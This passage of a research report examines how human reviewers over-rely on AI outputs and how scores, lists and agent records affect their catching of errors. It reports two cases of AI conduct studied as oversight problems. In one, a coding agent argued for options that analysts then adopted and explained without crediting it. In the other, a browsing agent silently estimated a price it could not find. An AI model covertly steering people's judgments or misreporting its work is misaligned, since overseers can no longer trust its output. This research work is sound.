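Time pressure seems to make over-reliance more harmful without necessarily making it more common. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without an AI's help. Experts under time pressure were no more likely to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong suggestion, but when they followed wrong advice, their accuracy fell much more than it did without time pressure.

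People also follow wrong advice when the work is easy. Lyell and colleagues (2017) had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice.

In extreme cases, a reviewer has no time to check anything. During the war in Gaza, Israeli analysts reportedly approved targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender after only a few seconds each. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors made in such conditions are wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias, because the analysts could not reasonably have verified the output.

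### Believing that the system knows more

The clearest evidence that people defer to an AI over their own judgment comes from a game. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) asked people whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's past choices. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when they were given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. Anchoring can't easily explain this, because participants had already formed their own view and the expert's advice should have been just as strong an anchor. However, this was only a game, and doctors and fraud analysts have more relevant experience to weigh against the advice.

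People's trust in an automated aid can survive evidence of its mistakes. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) found that most people expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. When the researchers explained why the aid might go wrong, people trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

In one study by Skitka and colleagues, where all the relevant information was easy to see, people who thought computers made better decisions were much more likely to follow a wrong recommendation. In a later study, the link was weak. The researchers suggest that when people have to look for the contrary information, attention and effort matter more than belief in computers.

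In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who accepted more of a biased AI's advice also tended to trust AI in health care more (r = 0.35). This moderate correlation can't show whether trust led people to accept the advice or the other way round.

Sometimes people go along with a system they don't believe in. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom preferred to use tools for predicting reoffending even though they did not think the tools were particularly reliable. They did so because it reduced the risk to themselves if a decision turned out badly. Teaching these people about the tools' errors would change little, since they already doubt them.

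### Not looking, or looking and still following

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into two forms. In the weak form, a person follows the system without looking at available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person has seen that evidence and follows the system anyway. Both forms require that the person could realistically have found the evidence, so a reviewer with one minute to decide shows neither if finding it would take an hour.

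They class the medical students' errors as weak automation bias because the errors arose partly from the students looking at less of the information that could have exposed the wrong advice. Their example of strong automation bias is the pathologists. In 67 of 560 estimates made with the AI's help, the pathologists adopted a suggestion that contradicted their own independent estimate. This improved the result 29 times and made it worse 38 times.

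One objection is that these experts may have felt unsure and reasonably followed an AI they expected to be right. If so, only people who follow the system despite being sure it is wrong would show strong automation bias, and there may be few of them.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply that what matters is whether people rely on the AI more than its accuracy justifies, however confident they feel. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. The AI rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's data included few people with such incomes, but follows the rating because the AI has usually been right. This is a mistake in reasoning, because the officer had a specific reason to doubt this rating.

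The example is convincing, but it depends on knowing what the officer knew, and the pathologists' results don't include what the pathologists knew. The difference between 38 harmful changes and 29 helpful ones is also small enough to be due to chance, so it's far from clear that the pathologists were wrong to defer as often as they did.

The two forms seem to call for different remedies. Someone who doesn't look at the evidence needs more time, fewer competing tasks, or a screen that puts the contrary evidence beside the AI's answer. Someone who has already seen the evidence isn't helped by these changes, and needs instead to learn when the system tends to fail and to be able to disagree without being punished. This is an inference from the definitions, not an experimental result. Jovchevski and colleagues, however, recommend the same tools for both forms, namely ones that prompt people to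 reflect or give them reasons to doubt the AI's output.

### What a review of 35 studies supports

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. They found that explanations of an AI's output can make people more willing to accept the system, but are often not enough to improve decisions. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could even increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. People who put more effort into verification were less likely to accept bad recommendations, so Romeo and Conti think the most promising approach is to get people to check the output themselves.

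The evidence on experience is less consistent. An earlier review found that experience may reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. This fits the mammogram experiment, where very experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions. But Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that training alone does not prevent it. In a recent example, the physicians in Pakistan followed planted errors even after a 20-hour course on AI.

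The review can't show how common over-reliance is, because Romeo and Conti selected studies that were about over-reliance. They could have missed studies in which people used an AI's advice well, since those researchers might never have used the term. They also left out conference papers, which account for much of what computer scientists publish. And they treat automation bias as the same thing as complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that seems reliable, so the review is of limited help in deciding between attention and trust as causes.

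### Experts who don't mention the AI's influence

Reviewers may not be able to say how much an AI has influenced them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyse data and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis included four decisions with two defensible options each. For each decision, the agent made the best honest case for one option, chosen by a coin flip that the analysts didn't know about.

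*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial in which analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anchoring on the first answer they saw doesn't fully explain this, because when analysts had already taken a side, the agent's preference raised the chance that they would switch by 53 percentage points. Its preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance.

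Afterwards, most analysts remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Both options were defensible, so these analysts did not approve errors. Accepting the agent's choice was a reasonable way to save time, and they might have rejected a bad one. The trial also did not test whether a persuasive colleague would have influenced them just as much. The result still matters to anyone who audits human checks by reading the reviewers' reasons, because these analysts gave sensible arguments and, in most cases, no sign of where the arguments came from.

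### Losing the skill to notice errors

A reviewer can also approve an error after losing the ability to recognise it. The colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) offers possible evidence of such a loss. It followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the change to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

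The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI, so something else, such as workload, may have changed at the same time. The study covers 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. In the second period, doctors using the AI found growths in 25.3% of patients, also below the original rate. Since such aids usually increase detection, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed.

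The date of the procedure determined whether doctors used the AI, so they could not have saved it for harder patients. But three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, a habit that is perhaps easier to break. The study also didn't measure whether they became worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which matters most for human review.

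### Screeners who overrode faulty scores

Reviewers do sometimes notice a system's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect decide which reports to investigate, and a statistical tool gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff saw with the ones the tool should have produced. They found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

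This study looked at errors that occurred in real work, which makes it more informative in some ways than an experiment with planted errors. It shows that staff could tell faulty scores from sound ones to some extent, but not that they made the right decision about each child, which is much harder to establish.

The call screeners had information that many other reviewers lack. They knew what the caller had reported, such as an injury or a child left alone, and the tool did not use this. They could also look up the family's history in the county records that the tool relied on, so they had a chance of noticing when a score didn't fit. The county had made these decisions without the tool until 2016, so experienced staff knew how to judge a report themselves.

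Gun-alert reviewers and fraud analysts mostly see what the software has already analysed, so they could be as careful as the screeners and still find nothing to contradict it. Evidence is not always enough. The Greek teachers had a list of the correct answers and still left much of the error uncorrected, but they were marking an imaginary pupil's work in a survey, while the screeners were deciding whether someone should check on a child.

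## How should uncertainty and anomaly scores be shown to a reviewer?

The Allegheny County screeners could compare a faulty score with what the caller had just told them. A reviewer with less evidence depends more on what the number means and how the screen presents it. An anomaly score measures only how unusual a case is, so an organisation has to work out how often similar cases were real problems before the score can guide a decision. In experiments, even accurate confidence figures often did not improve people's decisions, partly because the same cases were hard for both people and the AI.

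### How an anomaly score arises

Many anomaly scores come from isolation forests, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in *Isolation Forest* (2008). An isolation forest measures how easily random splits of the data separate one case from the rest. Most earlier methods built a profile of normal cases and looked for cases that didn't fit it.

*RIFT* (2026) describes the steps. The program takes a random sample of cases, picks a feature at random, such as the payment amount, and splits the cases at a random value between the lowest and highest in the sample. It splits each group again in the same way until every case is alone or the splitting reaches a set depth. A case's path length is the number of splits needed to isolate it. The program repeats the process on new samples and averages the path lengths. By default, Weka's *IsolationForest*, a free version of the method, does this 100 times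 with 256 cases each time.

Suppose a sample contains 255 payments between $5 and $200, and one of $5,000. If the amount is the only feature, a random cut between $5 and $5,000 has a 96% chance of falling above $200 and isolating the large payment immediately. A payment of $40 takes many more cuts to isolate because it has many close neighbours.

*Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026), which looks for faults in a particle accelerator, gives the formula for the score:

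score = 2^(−average path length ÷ expected path length)

For a sample of n cases, the expected path length is 2 × (ln(n − 1) + 0.577) − 2(n − 1)/n. With 256 cases, this comes to 10.24 splits.

| Average splits needed to isolate the case | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 1.6 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 10.2 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.44 |

Another common score is reconstruction error, the difference between a case and the copy a neural network makes after compressing it. This error tends to be large for cases unlike those the network was trained on.

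### Why a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of fraud

A score of 0.9 means that random cuts isolated the payment after about 1.6 splits on average. The formula doesn't measure fraud, and the program doesn't need records of which past payments were fraudulent, so the $5,000 payment scores about 0.93 whether a thief made it or a customer bought a piano.

The score also depends on which facts the system records. If it recorded the hour as well as the amount, and the hour was ordinary, about half of the cuts would fall on the hour, and the same payment would score about 0.87. Adding 20 more unremarkable facts would bring the score much closer to 0.5, although the risk of fraud would not have changed.

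Fraud can also look ordinary to an isolation forest. If a gang makes 60 nearly identical payments, each one has 59 close neighbours and takes many cuts to isolate, so its anomaly score is low. This is one reason to group similar transactions for review, as the Capital One tool does. According to Ding and colleagues, that tool uses a different scoring method, in which a low score means a case is unusual. An analyst who read its scores like those of an isolation forest would review the most ordinary payments first.

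A score is easily confused with a rate. If 1% of cases are anomalies, reviewers' systems usually flag the 1% with the highest scores. The particle accelerator paper instead defines a case as anomalous if its score exceeds the expected proportion of anomalies. Taken literally, this rule would flag every case that scored above 0.01, which is practically all of them.

### Turning a score into a rate

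A bank can show what a score means by grouping past alerts with similar scores and calculating the share that turned out to be fraud. The table below uses invented figures, and its last column gives the 95% confidence interval for that share.

| Anomaly score | Past alerts with a known outcome | Fraud | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60–0.69 | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% | 0.9–2.5% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 3.5–10% |
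| 0.80 or more | 25 | 4 | 16% | 6–35% |

For a new alert that scores 0.74, the screen can show "12 of the last 200 alerts like this were fraud". This is more informative than "0.74" or "6%" because the analyst can see how many past alerts the figure is based on.

The bank should then check whether the rate still holds for new alerts. If the true rate stays at 6%, the next 200 alerts could easily contain 6 to 18 frauds, but 30 would mean that something had changed. The bank should also check important groups separately, since a figure that is right on average can be wrong for some of them, as the mammogram scores were for women who had had breast surgery.

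The most serious problems often have the fewest past cases. In the table, the highest scores matter most, but the bank has only 25 past alerts with those scores. Wider score groups would contain more cases, but would mix alerts with different risks. Even with no errors on record, an organisation needs about 300 cases to show with 95% confidence that an error happens less than 1% of the time. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested whether three sets of medical images were large enough to support such claims about severe errors. The data supported an overall limit of 5% for COVID-19 and for skin lesions, but not for squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. None of the three sets had enough severe cases to support a 1% limit, even if there had been no errors.

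Old counts can also mislead, because fraudsters adapt, customers shop differently in December, and a software update can change what a score of 0.74 means. Using only recent alerts helps, but leaves fewer to count, and the most recent may not have a reliable outcome yet because cardholders can take weeks to notice a fraud. Showing "12 fraud, 170 cleared, 18 still open" would be more honest than counting the open cases as harmless.

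Showing analysts how often a kind of alert turns out to be fraud can distort later figures. If the rate is low, they may examine those alerts less carefully and confirm fewer, so the next count will be lower even if the amount of fraud is the same. The bank can avoid this by basing the figures on cardholders' complaints or on a careful second review of a random sample.

Finally, the bank knows most about the alerts its analysts reviewed. Suppose 1,000 alerts scored between 0.70 and 0.79, but analysts checked only the 200 largest payments. The 6% rate applies to large payments and may be quite wrong for the other 800. Analysts could estimate the error by reviewing a random sample of those 800.

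### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

An AI's output can be uncertain because the evidence is ambiguous. A blurred character on a number plate could be an 8 or a B, and training the AI on more blurred plates won't settle which it is. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. An AI can also be unreliable because a case, such as a scan from a new type of machine, is unlike its training data. This is epistemic uncertainty, and training on scans from that machine would reduce it.

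When the evidence is ambiguous, the reviewer should look for a different kind of evidence, because looking at the same image for longer, or asking a colleague to look at it, probably won't help much. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) describes a breast cancer patient whose level of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, was unclear to the AI. The appropriate response was another laboratory test. A fraud analyst might phone the customer. If no further evidence is available, the reviewer has to consider how likely each error is and how much harm it would do, and choose the action with the lower expected harm.

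When a case is unfamiliar to the AI, the reviewer should judge it without relying on the AI's answer, or pass it to someone who knows that kind of case. Nobody has tested the AI's accuracy on such cases, so its stated confidence means little. The reviewer should also check for a simple fault, such as a camera that has moved, and report the case so that the developers can add similar ones to the training data.

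A confidence figure alone doesn't show whether a case resembles the training data. Many classifiers have to divide 100% among the answers they know, so they can give 95% to one of them even when none is right. An anomaly score can indicate how unusual the case is, and the screen could then display a warning such as "unlike the cases this system learned from" separately from the AI's confidence.

### Confidence percentages

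An early experiment on AI confidence, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in a 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They practised on 20 people and then judged 40 more, giving their own answer before seeing anything from the AI. Some then saw a message saying that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate, and used frequencies because earlier work had found them easier to understand than probabilities. Participants could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's.

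Showing people the AI's confidence changed when they trusted it, as intended. When its confidence was above 80%, people who saw the figure switched to the AI's answer much more often than people who didn't. Those who didn't see the figure switched about equally often at every confidence level.

Yet the final answers were no more accurate. Alone, people were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. When the AI's confidence was high, most people already agreed with it, so there were few answers left to correct. When its confidence was low, people's own answers were no better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence figures might help more if the person had information the model lacked. They told some participants that the model had no information about marital status, but that model was almost as accurate as the full one, so the extra information gave participants little advantage. With only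 nine people in each of the eight versions of the experiment, a modest benefit could also have gone unnoticed.

People can fail to use an AI's accuracy figure even when doing so would help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet seeing its answers raised their own accuracy only to 49.8%. Adding explanations made them more confident but no more accurate (48.8%), much as it did for the merchant's fraud analysts.

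### Graded alarms

A graded alarm has more than two states, for example "possible", "likely" and "almost certain" instead of on and off. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested such alarms with people who were doing a tracking task while checking a display of four numbers for a signal. They found that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks. Showing how likely a signal was could help people divide their attention without necessarily giving them more to attend to.

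Graded alarms can make people respond less often, which helps if the alarms they ignore are false. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (2005), Bustamante and Bliss found that people who knew how likely each alarm was to be true responded to fewer alarms overall but were better at choosing the true ones, especially when busy.

Raising the threshold of an on-off alarm is simpler than adding stages and may work as well. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) compared three-stage and four-stage alarms with two on-off alarms, one with a low threshold and one with a high threshold. People were better at telling real problems from false alarms with the four-stage or high-threshold alarm than with the low-threshold one, but the three-stage alarm brought no such improvement. People missed the fewest problems with the high-threshold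 alarm, even though that alarm itself missed more problems than the others.

This can happen because people ignore alarms that are often false. Suppose there are 100 real problems. A low-threshold alarm sounds for 95 of them, but people respond to only 60% of its alarms, so they deal with 57. A high-threshold alarm sounds for 80, and people respond to 95% of those, so they deal with 76. The result would reverse if people responded to nearly every alarm, as a dedicated reviewer with a short queue might. Raising the threshold on a school's gun alerts because of this experiment would be a mistake without first checking how many alerts the reviewers ignore.

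### Sets of possible answers

An AI can give a list of possible answers instead of a single one, with a longer list when the AI is less certain. Conformal prediction sets the length of the list so that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past cases with known diagnoses that the AI did not train on. For each case, it records the probability the AI gave to the correct diagnosis, then finds the tenth lowest of these, say 15%. For each new patient, the system lists every diagnosis the AI gives at least 15%. If the AI gives disease A 93%, the list contains only A. If it gives B 45%, D 40%, C 10% and A 5%, the list contains B and D. The AI's probabilities don't need to be well calibrated, because the past cases set the cut-off, but the new patients must come from the same mix of cases as the old ones.

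The guarantee is an average over all patients. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) overstates it in a similar example, interpreting a 95% list of B and D as a 95% probability that the patient has one of them. Suppose the lists contain the right answer for 98% of 800 easy cases and 83% of 200 hard ones. The overall rate is 95%, but in a hard case there is a 17% chance that the right answer is missing from the list. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues give the same warning about long lists in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024).

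The coverage guarantee is also an average over the different sets of past cases a hospital might use for calibration. It formally holds even for very small sets, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this could encourage doctors to use too few cases. If many hospitals each set a 90% target using 19 cases, about one in 20 would get lists that contain the right answer less than 77% of the time. With 999 cases each, that threshold would rise to about 88%.

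Researchers sometimes report how many of the AI's mistakes a list "rescues". In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, the list contained the right cancer type in 79.7% of the cases where the AI's top answer was wrong. A high figure like this follows almost automatically from the guarantee. If an AI is right 75% of the time and its lists contain the right answer 95% of the time, the lists must rescue 20 of every 25 mistakes, or 80%. The figure doesn't measure how often a doctor would pick the right answer from the list.

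Long lists can also distract reviewers. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compared the lists with the range of answers several experts gave for each case. The lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely classes.

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether people benefit from the lists. They gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: recognising an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. A third of the participants had no help, a third saw the AI's top three answers, and a third saw a conformal list. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often. On all three tasks, people were more accurate with the conformal lists than with the top-three lists. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% against 55.4%.

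Most of the benefit came when the list held a single answer, which told people that the AI was fairly sure. But the experiment didn't test showing everyone the AI's single best answer with its confidence. The AI's best answer alone was more accurate than people with the lists on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, the AI's best answer was right 67.2% of the time.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) did include the single answer. In the study, 600 people labeled photographs using 1,000 possible labels. They had either no AI help, the AI's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal list. The top answer and the top ten came with confidence scores, but the conformal list did not. The researchers altered some photographs with effects such as blur, snow or frost, so that they no longer resembled the training data. They called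 a photograph hard if the AI gave the correct label a low probability.

| Photographs | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, hard, about 8 labels listed | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, about 30 labels listed | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, about 91 labels listed | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy photographs, the longer lists gave people more chances to choose a wrong label. On hard ones, they gave people alternatives to a top answer that was often wrong, and nearly always wrong if the photograph had been altered. People without AI scored 23.6% on the photographs in the third row and 52.2% on those in the fourth, and both times did better than people who saw the top answer. In the last row, people who saw the list of 91 labels did no better than people without AI.

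The lists still contained the right answer for 90% of the hard altered photographs chosen for the experiment. Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee this, because the altered photographs were unlike those used to set the cut-off. With another model or another kind of alteration, the lists might have failed too.

These lists suit problems with many possible answers, such as naming a disease, but are much less useful for yes-or-no decisions. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022), a study of prostate samples, notes that a yes-or-no list can contain one answer, both or neither. A list with both means that the AI can't rule out either answer. An empty list may mean that the sample resembles neither cancer nor healthy tissue, though this depends on how the system calculates the scores.

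A list also leaves out information the reviewer may need. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use such a list is not well defined. If a list contains "harmless mole" and "melanoma", the doctor can't tell whether the chance of melanoma is 16% or 80%. A reviewer can weigh a calibrated probability directly against the harm of each error, so a fraud analyst would probably learn more from "12 of the last 200 alerts like this were fraud" than from a list.

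For longer outputs, someone must first define what counts as a right answer. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) covers systems that write several versions of an X-ray report and guarantee that at least one will be acceptable in a chosen share of cases. An automatic test of acceptability compares each version with the original radiologist's report, so it penalises a version that correctly mentions something the radiologist left out, and it treats trivial and dangerous differences alike. The researchers instead had radiologists judge the versions against the images.

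### Marking doubtful words in a language model's answer

A language model's answer can contain a dozen claims, some much less reliable than others, so marking the doubtful ones seems sensible. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, along with GPT-4o mini's answers, four of which were wrong. Participants could follow links in the model's answers or search the web before giving their final answers.

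Four groups saw the same answers with different information about uncertainty. The first group saw none, and the second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw doubtful words highlighted in red.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Clicked a link | Final accuracy |
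|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 82.7% | 51.7% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| One figure for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | no clear change | 61.7% |
| A figure for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | no clear change | 64.8% |

Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, by about six percentage points whether it was right or wrong. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, the extra agreement hurt accuracy as much as it helped. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same change would have raised accuracy by nearly five points, but people would still have caught a smaller share of the wrong answers, about 43% instead of 48%.

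The argument diagram didn't increase agreement or improve people's accuracy, but people who saw it checked less. They were less likely to click a link, and 24.7% searched the web, compared with 34.2% of those who saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer from it. But the same model produced both the answer and the figures in the diagram, so people who relied on those figures were using the AI to check its own answer.

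The highlights were also weak because they were based on the probability the model gave each word as it wrote. A model can give "illness" a low probability only because "disease" would do just as well, and give the name of the wrong drug a high probability. The reviewer then sees "illness" in red and the wrong drug unmarked.

Each display used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different design, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences. The researchers also didn't select answers with good estimates, so better estimates, particularly ones based on checking claims against a source, could produce better results.

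### Records of an AI agent's steps

An AI agent that browses the web or edits files can take dozens of steps before it gives a result. Many agents show a record of these steps so that a person can check their work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how well this works, each with 12 technology company employees. All three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

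In the first study, participants asked the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it instead, and only three of those six participants noticed. The record included the necessary details, but people found it long and repetitive.

The second study compared three summaries of the record: a flowchart of the main steps, a short text that linked each statement to a screenshot, and a checklist of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family would bring no guests. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. They used each summary on different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to errors that were easier to spot.

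Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows that the agent visited the right page, but not that it misread the price there. The checklist directed attention to the result, but it took the longest to use, and people using it turned to the full record more often to understand what had happened.

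For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged eight answers, half with this new display and half with the ordinary record. When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. Judging by the reported figures, though, they recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, entirely because of two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary record.

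When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The green ticks on the checklist may partly explain this. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick, so the summary repeated the agent's mistake in a more convincing form. A tick would be better evidence if it came from a separate check of the web page.

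Participants liked seeing the agent's assumptions and wanted to know when it had looked for something and not found it. These were two of the most useful parts of the displays, but they are easy to leave out of a record. A one-line note such as "Youth price not found; estimated from the adult price" would have exposed the most common error in the aquarium task. However, the agent can write such a note only if it detects that it made an estimate.

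### When to show the evidence and when to hide the score

A number is most useful for deciding what to look at first. An analyst with 3,000 alerts can't read the evidence behind all of them, but can use a calibrated rate to put the ones most likely to be real at the top. The rate can also help someone decide how much certainty to demand before blocking a card or calling the police.

Once a reviewer has opened a case, the evidence is often more useful than a score, if the reviewer can interpret it and has time to do so. For people who have begun to ignore alarms, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) describe access to information about an alarm's validity as an alternative to graded alarms. Air traffic controllers have this kind of access because they can see the aircraft. A school reviewer needs the video from before and after the alert more than a score such as "87% gun", because the score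 comes from the image the reviewer is already looking at. But checking evidence takes attention away from other work, so a reliable alarm may be better for a nurse with six patients.

The evidence shown to the reviewer should include something the AI didn't produce. A summary of an agent's steps or a model's reasons can be clear and persuasive and still contain the original error. A link to the web page, the customer's past orders or the original scan gives the reviewer a chance to find that error.

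There is a good case for hiding the AI's score until the reviewer has looked at the evidence. A high score can influence how the reviewer reads the evidence, which may add to the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists. People also seem harder to sway once they have formed a view. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence people had before seeing the AI's answer reduced their odds of adopting a conflicting answer by about 42%. This resistance protects them from bad advice but also makes them reject good advice, so it helps only if their confidence is justified. In the census experiment, everyone answered first, and the AI's confidence figures still didn't improve their accuracy.

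Hiding the score also has a drawback, since the merchant's fraud analysts worked faster and declined fewer honest payments when they could see it. A merchant with thousands of similar payments may reasonably show the score from the start, while a hospital could hide it for scans on which a missed tumour would be serious. Another option is to hide the AI's answer only when it is likely to mislead. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* suggests withholding it for hard, unfamiliar images that would need a very long list of possible labels, since people did just as well on those without help.

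Reviewers can also guess a hidden score from a case's place in the queue. If the riskiest cases always come first, a reviewer will suspect the first scan of the morning before examining it. A clinic can avoid this by using the scores to choose which scans to read that day and then shuffling them.

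## Which review procedures help people catch errors?

Planting known errors among real cases has the strongest evidence, mainly for measuring how many errors reviewers catch. Hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has decided helped in some experiments but not in others. Telling people that AI makes mistakes takes almost no effort but doesn't reliably help.

### Answering before seeing the AI's output

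A reviewer who answers before seeing the AI's answer has to examine the case instead of judging whether that answer looks reasonable. If the two answers differ, the reviewer also knows that at least one is wrong.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion straight away. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they could see it.

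| | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing raised the share of AI errors people caught from 8% to 27%, though people without any AI did far better on the same meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject more of the AI's correct suggestions. Judging by the averages, people subject to forcing picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. If that rough estimate is right, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases.

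The three kinds of forcing had similar effects, so the experiment gives no reason to choose answering first over a simple delay. People caught fewer of the system's errors when they used versions they liked and trusted more. A company that asks its staff which review screen they prefer may therefore choose the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a less encouraging randomised experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* that November, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0% in successive blocks. By Neely's account, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Physicians who formed their own view first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first, and in the last block they did worse,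 with 52% correct against 65%.

The AI was always wrong in that block, so every correct answer was a catch. A catch rate of 58% is higher than even very experienced radiologists achieved in the mammogram experiment. But the researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual display, so the physicians had worse evidence. This may be why answering first failed. A physician misled by the mismatch would give a wrong first answer, and an AI that was also wrong might then agree with it. The gap could also be due to chance, since the experiment was small and Neely gives no margin of error. Some participants (38%) were still in training.

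Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. An organisation can detect such a change much more easily by testing the AI each week on 50 cases with known answers. The AI should get about 45 right if it is 90% accurate and about 30 if it is 60% accurate.

People who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer can still adopt its confidence without looking at the evidence again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed their own mammogram readings with an AI. They sometimes changed a grade because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

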